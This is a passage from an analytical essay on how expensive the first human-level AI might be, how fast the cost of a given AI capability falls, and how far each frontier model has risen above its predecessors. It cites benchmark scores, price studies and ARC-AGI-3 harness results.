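METR (2026) has since proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which compares the returns from spending on AI agents and on human labour. It suits problems that experts have long worked on, where every further gain is hard. METR's example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's very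 uncertain estimate that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, to make training another 1% faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. To match what people would achieve for $10,000, a model would have to make training about 4% faster. The Decoder describes the agents' contributions so far as small.

### Open problems in mathematics

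Some tasks have no wage to compare with, because nobody has ever done them. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on them. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of work. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

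GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. Budgeting $300 for each problem comes to about $20,000 in total, so the expected price of a solution is about $10,000, most of it spent on failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom think $10,000 may be a modest price for an important result.

The testers accidentally gave Astra a larger budget than they intended. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so they used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. With the larger budget, Astra also solved a third problem for $405, but that solution didn't count towards its score. On these figures, the whole run cost around $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of the three solutions.

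Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought the total to five solved problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. Astra solved one problem on each of its six attempts, the cheapest of which cost $47. It made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none. So the price of a new ability varies widely even within one field, and nobody knows beforehand which problems will be cheap to solve.

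These prices are low compared with the cost of human effort. The oldest of the five problems dates from 1931, and $10,000 would pay a mathematician for perhaps a few weeks. The comparison somewhat understates what Astra did, because it also had to write its proofs in Lean, which can take more work than finding them. It also leaves out the work Bloom had already done in choosing the problems and stating them precisely.

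Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This count is a poor guide to price without the number of failed attempts and the compute they used. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about either.

### Which tasks arrive cheap

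Extra reasoning helps little with tasks that people do by intuition. A developer can't get an early version of such a skill by spending more on each use, so the skill has to come from a better-trained model and will probably be cheap from the start. Translation, which takes GPT-5 few tokens, seems to be an example.

Work that takes people a long time and careful, methodical thought is more likely to be expensive when AI can first do it, because a developer can get the capability early by paying for long reasoning and many attempts. If a computer can check the results, as with programs and formal proofs, developers can train later models on the successful attempts, and the price may not stay high for long. Long projects that only an expert can judge, such as planning a research programme, will probably stay expensive for longer.

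A human-level system has to do all these kinds of work, so it could cost much less than a person on average even if it cost much more on the hardest tasks. Suppose an engineer earns $120 an hour. An AI can do 90% of the engineer's hours for $5 each, and the first system able to do the other 10% costs $350 for each of those hours. Using AI for the whole job would then cost about $40 an hour on average. But if the employer used AI for the easy hours and kept an engineer for the hard ones, the average would be only $16.50. The first system that could do the whole job would therefore be cheaper than an engineer overall, but not worth buying for the hardest tenth of the work.

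## How fast the cost falls afterwards

If the first human-level AI costs $1,000 for every hour of human work it does, it will replace hardly anybody. That expensive period will be short if the price of the same work falls to $50 within a year. Its length depends on how quickly an ability gets cheaper once it exists.

Researchers measure how fast the cost falls by choosing a test score and finding the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. METR (2026) treats a model's score as a function of the money spent on running it, and defines the price of a target score as the smallest amount that reaches it. If a model can't reach the target at any expense, the target has no price for that model. An ability's price history therefore starts when a model first has it.

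Estimates of how fast the price falls range from about 1.2-fold to 900-fold a year, where a tenfold fall leaves a tenth of the old price. The range is wide largely because researchers price different things.

### The price of GPT-4's science score

In March 2025 Epoch AI examined prices on six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and people's preferences between chatbots. For each benchmark, it took the score of a well-known model and looked for cheaper models that later did at least as well. The price per million tokens fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year:

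| Date | Cheapest model so far with at least GPT-4's score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

From the first price to the last, the price fell by a factor of 310 in 21 months, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is higher because it comes from a trend line through all six prices, and that line falls from $53 to eight cents. The rate depends even more on the dates chosen. The price fell about 130-fold a year up to May 2024, then hardly moved in the next seven months.

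The 900-fold figure seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same test. Epoch AI has only four such prices, which fell from $7.50 to 12 cents in the seven months to December 2024. This 60-fold fall amounts to 900-fold a year only if prices keep falling as fast for another five months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

### Pricing whole answers

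A price per token leaves out how many tokens an answer takes, which matters a great deal for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's argument about expensive inference, concedes that this makes Epoch's 2025 figures poor evidence. It adds that the figures are probably also unusually vulnerable to developers training models for the tests.

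The same article compares two models at a score of about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about five million in December. The newer model's tokens were almost three times as expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, which is roughly fivefold a year.

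Whole programming tasks have also become cheaper. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task in June 2023. By the summer of 2025, the open model Llama 3.3 could match its score for about a seventh of a cent a task. Across all scores, the cost halved about every two months, a 64-fold drop per year, though other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give 33- to 150-fold. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the cost halved every one to two and a half months.

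The WeirdML figures apply prices from the summer of 2025 to every model. That is reasonable for proprietary models, whose prices seldom change after release. But open models may have cost more when they were new, in which case the data would show the cost falling earlier than it did.

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year, on science and mathematics tests. They fitted this equation to the cost of running each model on a whole test:

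log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. For a fixed score, *c* gives the yearly change in cost. The fit leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer looking for value would ignore it. When Gundlach and colleagues included those models, they estimated that costs fell only about half as fast. Their estimate for fixing software bugs was similar to the others, but it is based on only 19 models, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

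The paper gives several reasons why its result is lower than Epoch AI's from 2025. It prices whole tests, includes far more models per test, and uses data that begin after the first big price drops.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year. The report, *The plunging price of thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, prices whole answers and assumes a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach the score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, describes its five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle games. In early 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could answer 81% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, an unusually fast 725-fold fall. By comparison, costs fell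 about 7- to 9-fold a year in the games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics.

The cost of achieving a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports an average fall of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and fivefold a year, although the pattern was clear in only three of the five tests. The early rate matters most for the first human-level AI, because no earlier model will have reached that level.

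### The price of an average model

The cheapest model that reaches a given score may be an unusual one that few people use. Two studies of the whole market find that the cost falls much more slowly.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers by price:

| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Time for prices to halve | Share of the variation the trend explains |
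|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Prices fell less than twofold a year even in the economy tier, and showed hardly any trend in the flagship tier. But sorting models by price hides most of the fall in the cost of a given ability. When the cost of an ability falls from $30 to $2, it moves from the flagship tier to the middle one, and the prices within each tier may not change. Du also estimates that the cost of equal quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year, which is well within Gundlach and colleagues' range.

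*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) draws on 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. The simplest index, which follows each model's own price from month to month, fell only 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. It misses nearly all of the improvement because companies mostly leave old models at their old price and introduce a better one for about the same money.

To include it, Zhu estimated a capability number for each model from its benchmark scores and fitted

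log(price) = a + b × capability + an effect for each month.

The month effects show how the price per token changes for a model of constant capability. It fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price rose slightly, so the whole fall came from better models.

Zhu's result depends heavily on the estimated gaps in capability between models. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that developers might have trained on them. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the calculation it reduced the estimated fall in price from 59% a year to 32%. A ranking can be right even if the scale exaggerates how much better the newer models are, which makes the price seem to fall faster.

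Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task, but the current version of the paper withdraws the result reported in an earlier one. The estimate rises with a seven-month window and falls with a 13-month window, but neither change is reliably different from zero. The main problem is that Zhu had only a single measurement, from the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model needs per task, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

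### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| WeirdML data | Whole tasks, cheapest model | 33- to 150-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Whole answers, cheapest model | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole tests, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens, all models, adjusted for capability | 1.4- to 2.4-fold |
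| Du | Tokens, within price tiers | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

Counting whole tasks explains part of the gap between Epoch AI's 2025 figures and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but WeirdML also counts whole tasks, and its data still show costs falling very fast. The difficulty of the target seems to matter at least as much. Within GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Small models can already reach the low scores, so the cost of reaching them has less room to fall.

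This probably also explains why Zhu's rates of price decline are low even for the cheapest models. The lowest price per token fell only 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57% a year among those above the 75th percentile. Both capability thresholds are modest by 2026 standards, and price per token excludes any savings from shorter answers.

Another reason is that Zhu's main index gives every model equal weight, even those few people buy. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a similar index fell about sevenfold, but it fell about 22-fold when Zhu gave popular models more weight. This sample covers only one year and one marketplace, but it suggests that customers move quickly to models that offer more for their money.

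The lowest available price is the better measure for predicting when human-level AI would undercut a wage, since a single affordable model would be enough. The average price across the market is more useful for estimating what businesses pay, because few of them switch models every month.

### Where the savings come from

An ability can become cheaper because smaller models acquire it, models need fewer tokens, computing gets cheaper, or sellers accept lower profits.

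Developers can use distillation to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one, or use only some of a model's parameters at a time. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which Du says reduces the computing per token 18-fold. Engineers also get more tokens out of the same model and chip. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once.

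Models have also learned to reason more briefly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The FrontierMath comparison shows how much a developer can save this way.

These savings may run out. Epoch AI thinks models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents, however good their training. Distilled models also tend to be brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than on other work. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score may therefore fall faster than the cost of doing useful work.

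Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models to separate the effect of technical progress from that of competition. Any company can run these models, so their price should stay close to the cost of running them. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they estimate that better methods alone cut the cost to about a third each year.

An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the effect of hardware differently, by comparing the costs of running old and new models at the same time on current chips. They estimated that the cost for open models fell 3- to 12-fold a year. They suspect that much of the very fast decline in other studies came from competition. Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, whereas better methods could keep reducing the cost for longer.

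Competition has caused some large price cuts. Du finds that price trends changed in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's original price and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents per million tokens. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for 55 cents, while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning reflected market power, because no company could profitably charge 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. But R1 has the same economical design as DeepSeek-V3, so part of the price gap may exist because R1 costs less to run.

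Du also attributes practically all of the fall in costs to software and design, and a slightly negative share to better chips. That estimate deserves little weight because the software share is a residual, so it includes whatever the calculation didn't measure, such as lower profits.

Whether prices fell because of lower costs or lower profits matters a great deal for the question of starting high. If competition makes a company halve its price, customers can afford twice as much work, but the company's chips can't run any more copies than before. The first price of human-level AI could also be a poor guide to how many copies its developer can run. If an hour of the system's work costs $200 to produce and the developer charges $1,000, the developer could run five times as many copies for its own research as an outsider would infer from the price. Emberson and Roodman think a markup like this,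 caused by scarcity, is a plausible reason prices fall fastest at first, though they didn't test it.

### Prices in 2026

People who pay for AI may not feel that it is getting cheaper. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* notes that subscribers' credits seem to run out sooner with each new generation of models. Many keep switching to the newest models, which cost more to use, while last year's level of capability gets cheaper.

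In a recent example, Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 performs like its more expensive model Fable 5.1 on many tasks. Xataka gives the price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. *Commodifying thinking*, a forum essay, gives $50 per million tokens written for Claude Fable. If that price applies to Fable 5.1 and both models write about the same number of tokens, customers can now get similar work for 60% less. The comparison relies on Anthropic's own claim and doesn't cover the tasks where Fable 5.1 is still better.

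It's less clear whether prices in general are falling. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. But Zhu's index didn't fall between January and July.

A chip shortage could also push prices up. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make the best models more expensive, especially for agents that have to keep track of a lot of text, while ordinary users turn to smaller models that soon catch up. The first human-level AI would be one of the best models, so in a shortage its price might stay high for longer than past trends suggest, even if the cost of running it kept falling.

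### From $1,000 an hour to $50

If the cost falls *r*-fold a year, the time it takes to get from a starting cost to a wage is

years = log(starting cost / wage) / log(*r*).

From $1,000 to $50 is a 20-fold fall. At tenfold a year, it takes log(20)/log(10) = 1.3 years, or about 16 months. The table gives the time to reach $50 from three starting costs:

| Fall per year | From $200 an hour | From $1,000 | From $10,000 |
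|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 months | 33 months | 58 months |
| 5-fold | 10 months | 22 months | 40 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 13-fold | 6 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| 50-fold | 4 months | 9 months | 16 months |

A cost that halves every two months takes nearly the same time to reach a given level as one that falls 50-fold a year. If the rate of decline instead slows steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, as in Emberson and Roodman's data, a cost of $1,000 falls to $50 after about ten months.

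If the cost falls tenfold a year, a system that starts out ten times as expensive as another takes only one more year to reach any given price. The period that Ord hoped would give safety researchers and governments time to prepare would therefore last one to three years in most of these cases.

The slower rows are probably the better guide for human-level AI. In the studies of test scores, the cheapest model for chess puzzles can differ from the cheapest for mathematics, but a cheap substitute for the first human-level system would have to match it at nearly everything. But the system could also speed up the fall in cost by working on more efficient methods itself. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues thought an AI workforce couldn't grow overwhelmingly fast at present rates of progress in efficiency, but that assumes the rates don't increase.

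The cost is also unlikely to fall smoothly. Zhu finds that two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the fall over a year and a half, because cheap new models entered the index then. The price of matching GPT-4's science score fell twelvefold in one week in early 2024, when Claude 3 Haiku came out. A similar drop could cut the price of human-level AI work from $300 an hour to $25, from far too expensive to a bargain. Employers would see that as a high start, even if AI had been able to do the work for a year.

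As the cost falls, a developer can also run more copies on the same budget. Suppose the developer spends $1 million an hour running its human-level system, about a sixth of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. At $1,000 per hour of human work, this pays for 1,000 human-equivalents.

| | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 3-fold a year, same budget | 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
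| Cost falls 10-fold a year, same budget | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost falls 3-fold a year, budget triples | 1,000 | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Cost falls 10-fold a year, budget triples | 1,000 | 30,000 | 900,000 |

The threefold rows use Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for better methods, which excludes cheaper chips. The tenfold rows are too optimistic if part of the fall in prices came from lower profit margins, since those don't reduce the developer's costs. Even so, a system that starts out roughly equivalent to the staff of a medium-sized company could be equivalent to the workforce of a large city two years later.

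Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that all the AI memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. If efficient models caught up with the first human-level system, the same chips could therefore run many times as many human-level agents.

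## How far each frontier model has risen above its predecessors

It is hard to predict how far the first human-level system will surpass the one before it, but developers have released new frontier models every few months since 2023, and testers have scored most of them. If each model has been only slightly better than the last, the first human-level system will probably be only slightly better than its predecessor, unless it works in a very different way.

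### One scale for many tests

No single test can track AI from 2023 to 2026, because tests that were hard for GPT-4 are too easy to tell later models apart. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many tests into one scale. It gives each model a single overall ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s. The model's expected score on the test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

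A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect them through shared tests. The points have no natural meaning, so a model at 150 isn't 20% more intelligent than one at 125.

These are some of the models that set a record on the index:

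| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Best model before o1-preview | By September 2024 | 130.3 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 136.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The two largest single gains came from OpenAI's first reasoning models. The first, o1-preview, beat the previous record by 5.9 points, and o1 then beat o1-preview by 6.1. Other models set records by smaller margins between o1 and GPT-5, and between GPT-5 and Astra.

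AI Impacts expresses steps in other technologies as years of progress, and doing the same here requires the earlier rate. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which puts the old rate at about eight points a year. These figures imply that either step equals about five months of progress at the newer rate, or about nine months at the old one.

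Nine months is the fairer figure for 2024, because the faster rate includes the gains from o1-preview and o1 and so makes their steps look more ordinary than they seemed at the time. Even together, the two steps amount to about a year and a half of progress at the old rate, far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call a jump a discontinuity.

A language model could hardly make a ten-year jump. At the old rate, it would have to beat its predecessor by 79 points, nearly twice the whole distance from GPT-4 to Astra. A model that went from GPT-5's level to Astra's in one step would have gained only about two years by this measure, so AI Impacts would ignore it, though it would certainly matter to users and rivals. The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore little comfort in a fast-moving field. It is more reassuring that no model has made even half a year's progress, at the current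 rate, in one step.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Progress looks much more sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games in which players must work out the controls and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried it on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. ARC Prize scores an AI by how many actions it takes on each level compared with the median person who finished that level, so slow trial and error scores poorly.

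When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but doesn't claim that it is AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

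The years-of-progress measure doesn't work here, because a six-month-old test has no earlier trend. ARC Prize also designs its tests around things that people can do and AI can't. AI scores on a new test therefore start near zero, and the first real progress is likely to look abrupt.

AI Impacts considered a similar case, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games with one method. The group said a large jump in recent AI would lead it to expect more such jumps if people had already been trying to improve on the same measure. ARC-AGI-3 only partly meets this condition, because developers had worked on games and ARC Prize's earlier puzzles for years but on this test for only a few months.

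### Ability that the test set-up hid

Astra's score also depended heavily on its harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information carries over between requests. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. On the day it published the 62.7% score, ARC Prize also published results from a second harness, which uses OpenAI's method of managing context. This harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of the game when it grows too long.

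| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher with the second harness at the lowest effort setting than with the first harness at the highest. In these games, keeping track of what had happened evidently mattered more than thinking at length before each move. With the second harness at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

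OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but did badly at simple games. They found that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

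The low scores were a poor guide to what Sol could do, since a person who forgot the reasons for every move would play badly too. ARC Prize still has a good case for its Standard harness, which lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms. ARC Prize also believes a true AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra still did much better than Sol when both used the same harness. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's context management, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%, though Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from games that ARC Prize keeps hidden.

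It isn't clear that Astra was much better than Opus 5. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that let Opus 5 clear every level. Opus 5 also scored 99.95% with Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, according to the kit's developers. If these claims are right, Opus 5 could already finish the whole test when it scored 30.16% in July, and people only had to find a better way to run it.

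Better software around a model could lead to a high start, a route that isn't covered by the hardware argument. If the software brings out a large hidden ability, the developer can update every copy already in service within days, without another training run. The new set-up may even be cheaper, as it was for Astra.

This matters less if customers already have the ability that the test missed. OpenAI says ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already used both settings, so Sol's customers largely had that ability and only the public score was behind. The work on Opus 5 is more worrying because it suggests that outsiders can find large gains in a model after its release. But such gains are easy to look for in games with a clear score, and a harness that helps a model finish those games might do little for a month of office work.

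### Smooth averages and steep tests

Epoch AI's formula shows how steady progress in ability can look sudden on a single test. Take two invented tests of difficulty 160, one with a steepness of 0.3 and the other of 0.9. At 15 points a year, a model developer moves down one row of this table every four months:

| Model's ability | Score on the gentle test | Score on the steep test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 5% | 0.01% |
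| 155 | 18% | 1% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 82% | 99% |
| 170 | 95% | 99.99% |

Someone who looked only at the steep test would see AI go from hopeless to nearly perfect in eight months, even though underlying ability rose at its usual pace.

ARC-AGI-3 scores may rise steeply as models improve. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to solve games with far more exploration than people need. A small improvement in understanding can therefore take a level from failure to a good score.

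The record scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this explanation. Solving the formula for s(C − D) turns each score into a number that should rise steadily if ability does. That number rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and by about 1.0 a month from July to September. On this view, Astra continued the trend that Opus 5 was on. Three points are very little evidence, though, and a score based on the number of actions may not follow the curve closely.

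The composite could also be smooth because it averages over many tests. If one skill leaps while others barely move, the index rises only slightly, and a skill that no test covers doesn't affect it at all. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks completely different depending on the measure:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |
| Artificial Analysis' index at Astra's launch | 61 | 61 |
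| The same index after a revision | 47 | 53 |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks on a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| ExploitBench, a test of hacking | 5.5% or 11.5% | 100% |

The Epoch figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 164, only two points below Astra, or less than two months of progress. The OSWorld scores and Astra's perfect ExploitBench score come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. TNW reports that OpenAI changed Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, using a reasoning setting that customers can't buy.

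Artificial Analysis' figures show how much the choice of tests matters. At launch, Astra tied with Sol on the firm's index and was five points behind Fable 5.1. Days later, the firm had rebuilt the index with harder tests. Although the models hadn't changed, Astra was now six points ahead of Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Whether to use a composite or a single test depends on the purpose. A forecast of how useful the next model will be across ordinary work should rely mainly on the composite. But a government worried about hacking needs to know how fast hacking skill is rising, and an average that includes mathematics and chart-reading could hide a dangerous leap in it.

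Jumps in single skills continued in November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The score on FrontierSWE, a hard programming test, rose less, from 56.3% to 69.9%. The curve can't fully explain the difference between these gains unless it is about three times as steep for the robot test.

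However, the robot score rose over more than one release. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* gives 39.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released between the two. Comparing each model only with the previous one of the same name makes progress look more sudden than it was.

### Moving scales and late releases

Composite scores also change after publication. Epoch AI refits its index as new results come in, and its estimate for Astra has fallen from 167 to 166. That one point barely affects the trend, but it is half of Astra's lead over Fable 5.1.

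Artificial Analysis' scale has shifted much more. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 at launch and 53 after the index was revised, and in November *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it about level with a model that scored 57. Scores are therefore comparable only within one version of the index. In the November version, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra ranks behind only Fable 5.2 and scores five points above GPT-6 Astra, a gain about as large as the one from Sol to Astra on the revised index.

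Release dates are another source of error, because developers use models internally before releasing them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's October estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was for a newer internal model than the one Anthropic released in November. METR had tested an early version of the released model, which was better at AI research than the final version.

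A constant delay before release would make every model appear later without changing the size of the steps. If developers always waited three months, their private models would be about four points ahead of the public record. But if a company holds a model back and releases its successor instead, the public sees as one step what the company's staff saw as two. People outside the company then see a high start, even though its technology improved gradually.

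### Superhuman at most things, unreliable at the rest

The composite's deeper problem as a guide to human-level AI is that it averages a model's skills, while a system can replace a person only if its weakest essential skill is good enough. AI Impacts argues that by the time that skill is good enough, the others may be far above any person's.

AI Impacts replies that people can use a machine's strengths before it can do the whole job. It also argues that if uneven skills caused large jumps, then jumps should occur whenever one kind of process replaces another, as cars replaced horses. Such replacements are common and large jumps are rare, so uneven skills can't often cause large jumps.

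The group admits that people can't use every strength of an AI system early. For example, a computer that reacts very fast but can't drive safely can't make a human driver react faster, so its speed doesn't help until it can drive the car itself.

The systems of 2026 have uneven abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the test's hardest set of problems. Yet over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks in OpenAI's research still needed human help. Astra is uneven even within mathematics, since it solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test. Lee puts its mathematical ability at 170 on the index and its software engineering at 164, three points behind Fable 5.1. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of overall progress.

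Whole jobs seem to be harder than the tests suggest. In October 2025, Jones reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that the best of several AI agents did only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects well enough for a reasonable client. Those agents are now far out of date, but the gap hasn't closed. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its own index.

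People disagree on how close Fable 5.2 is to human level. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick calls it "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. From a single request, the model worked out how to control an undocumented keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. But Mollick thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, in ways that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models.

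No system has clearly reached human level, so nobody can yet measure how high the first one will start, but we can estimate how far ahead of people its best skills might be. Suppose AI passes human experts in mathematics in 2026 but can't manage a long project alone until 2029, and each skill improves by 15 points a year. By 2029 its mathematics would be 45 points above the level where it overtook the experts, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and Astra.

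An employer who waited for an AI that could completely replace a human worker would suddenly get a far better mathematician than any human, even though the developer's previous model would have been almost as good at mathematics. The first human-level AI could therefore start far above people and still be only slightly better than its predecessor.

People already benefit from AI's mathematical ability, because they can use it for proofs while managing the projects themselves. They benefit less from its speed as long as agents have to wait for corrections. Anthropic says one of its engineers had Fable 5.2 direct more than 1,000 agents around the clock for eight days, and they produced a working prototype of an operating system. If such runs became reliable in most kinds of work within one or two model releases, the amount of work AI finishes without help could jump even if the index kept rising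 at its usual rate.

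## What growth models and expert surveys predict

Some researchers forecast human-level AI with growth models, which calculate how fast AI will improve based on the money, chips and research work that go into it. Others survey experts. Both methods deal mostly with how fast AI improves around and after human level, so they only indirectly indicate how far above earlier systems the first human-level AI would be.

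### From a fifth of the work to all of it

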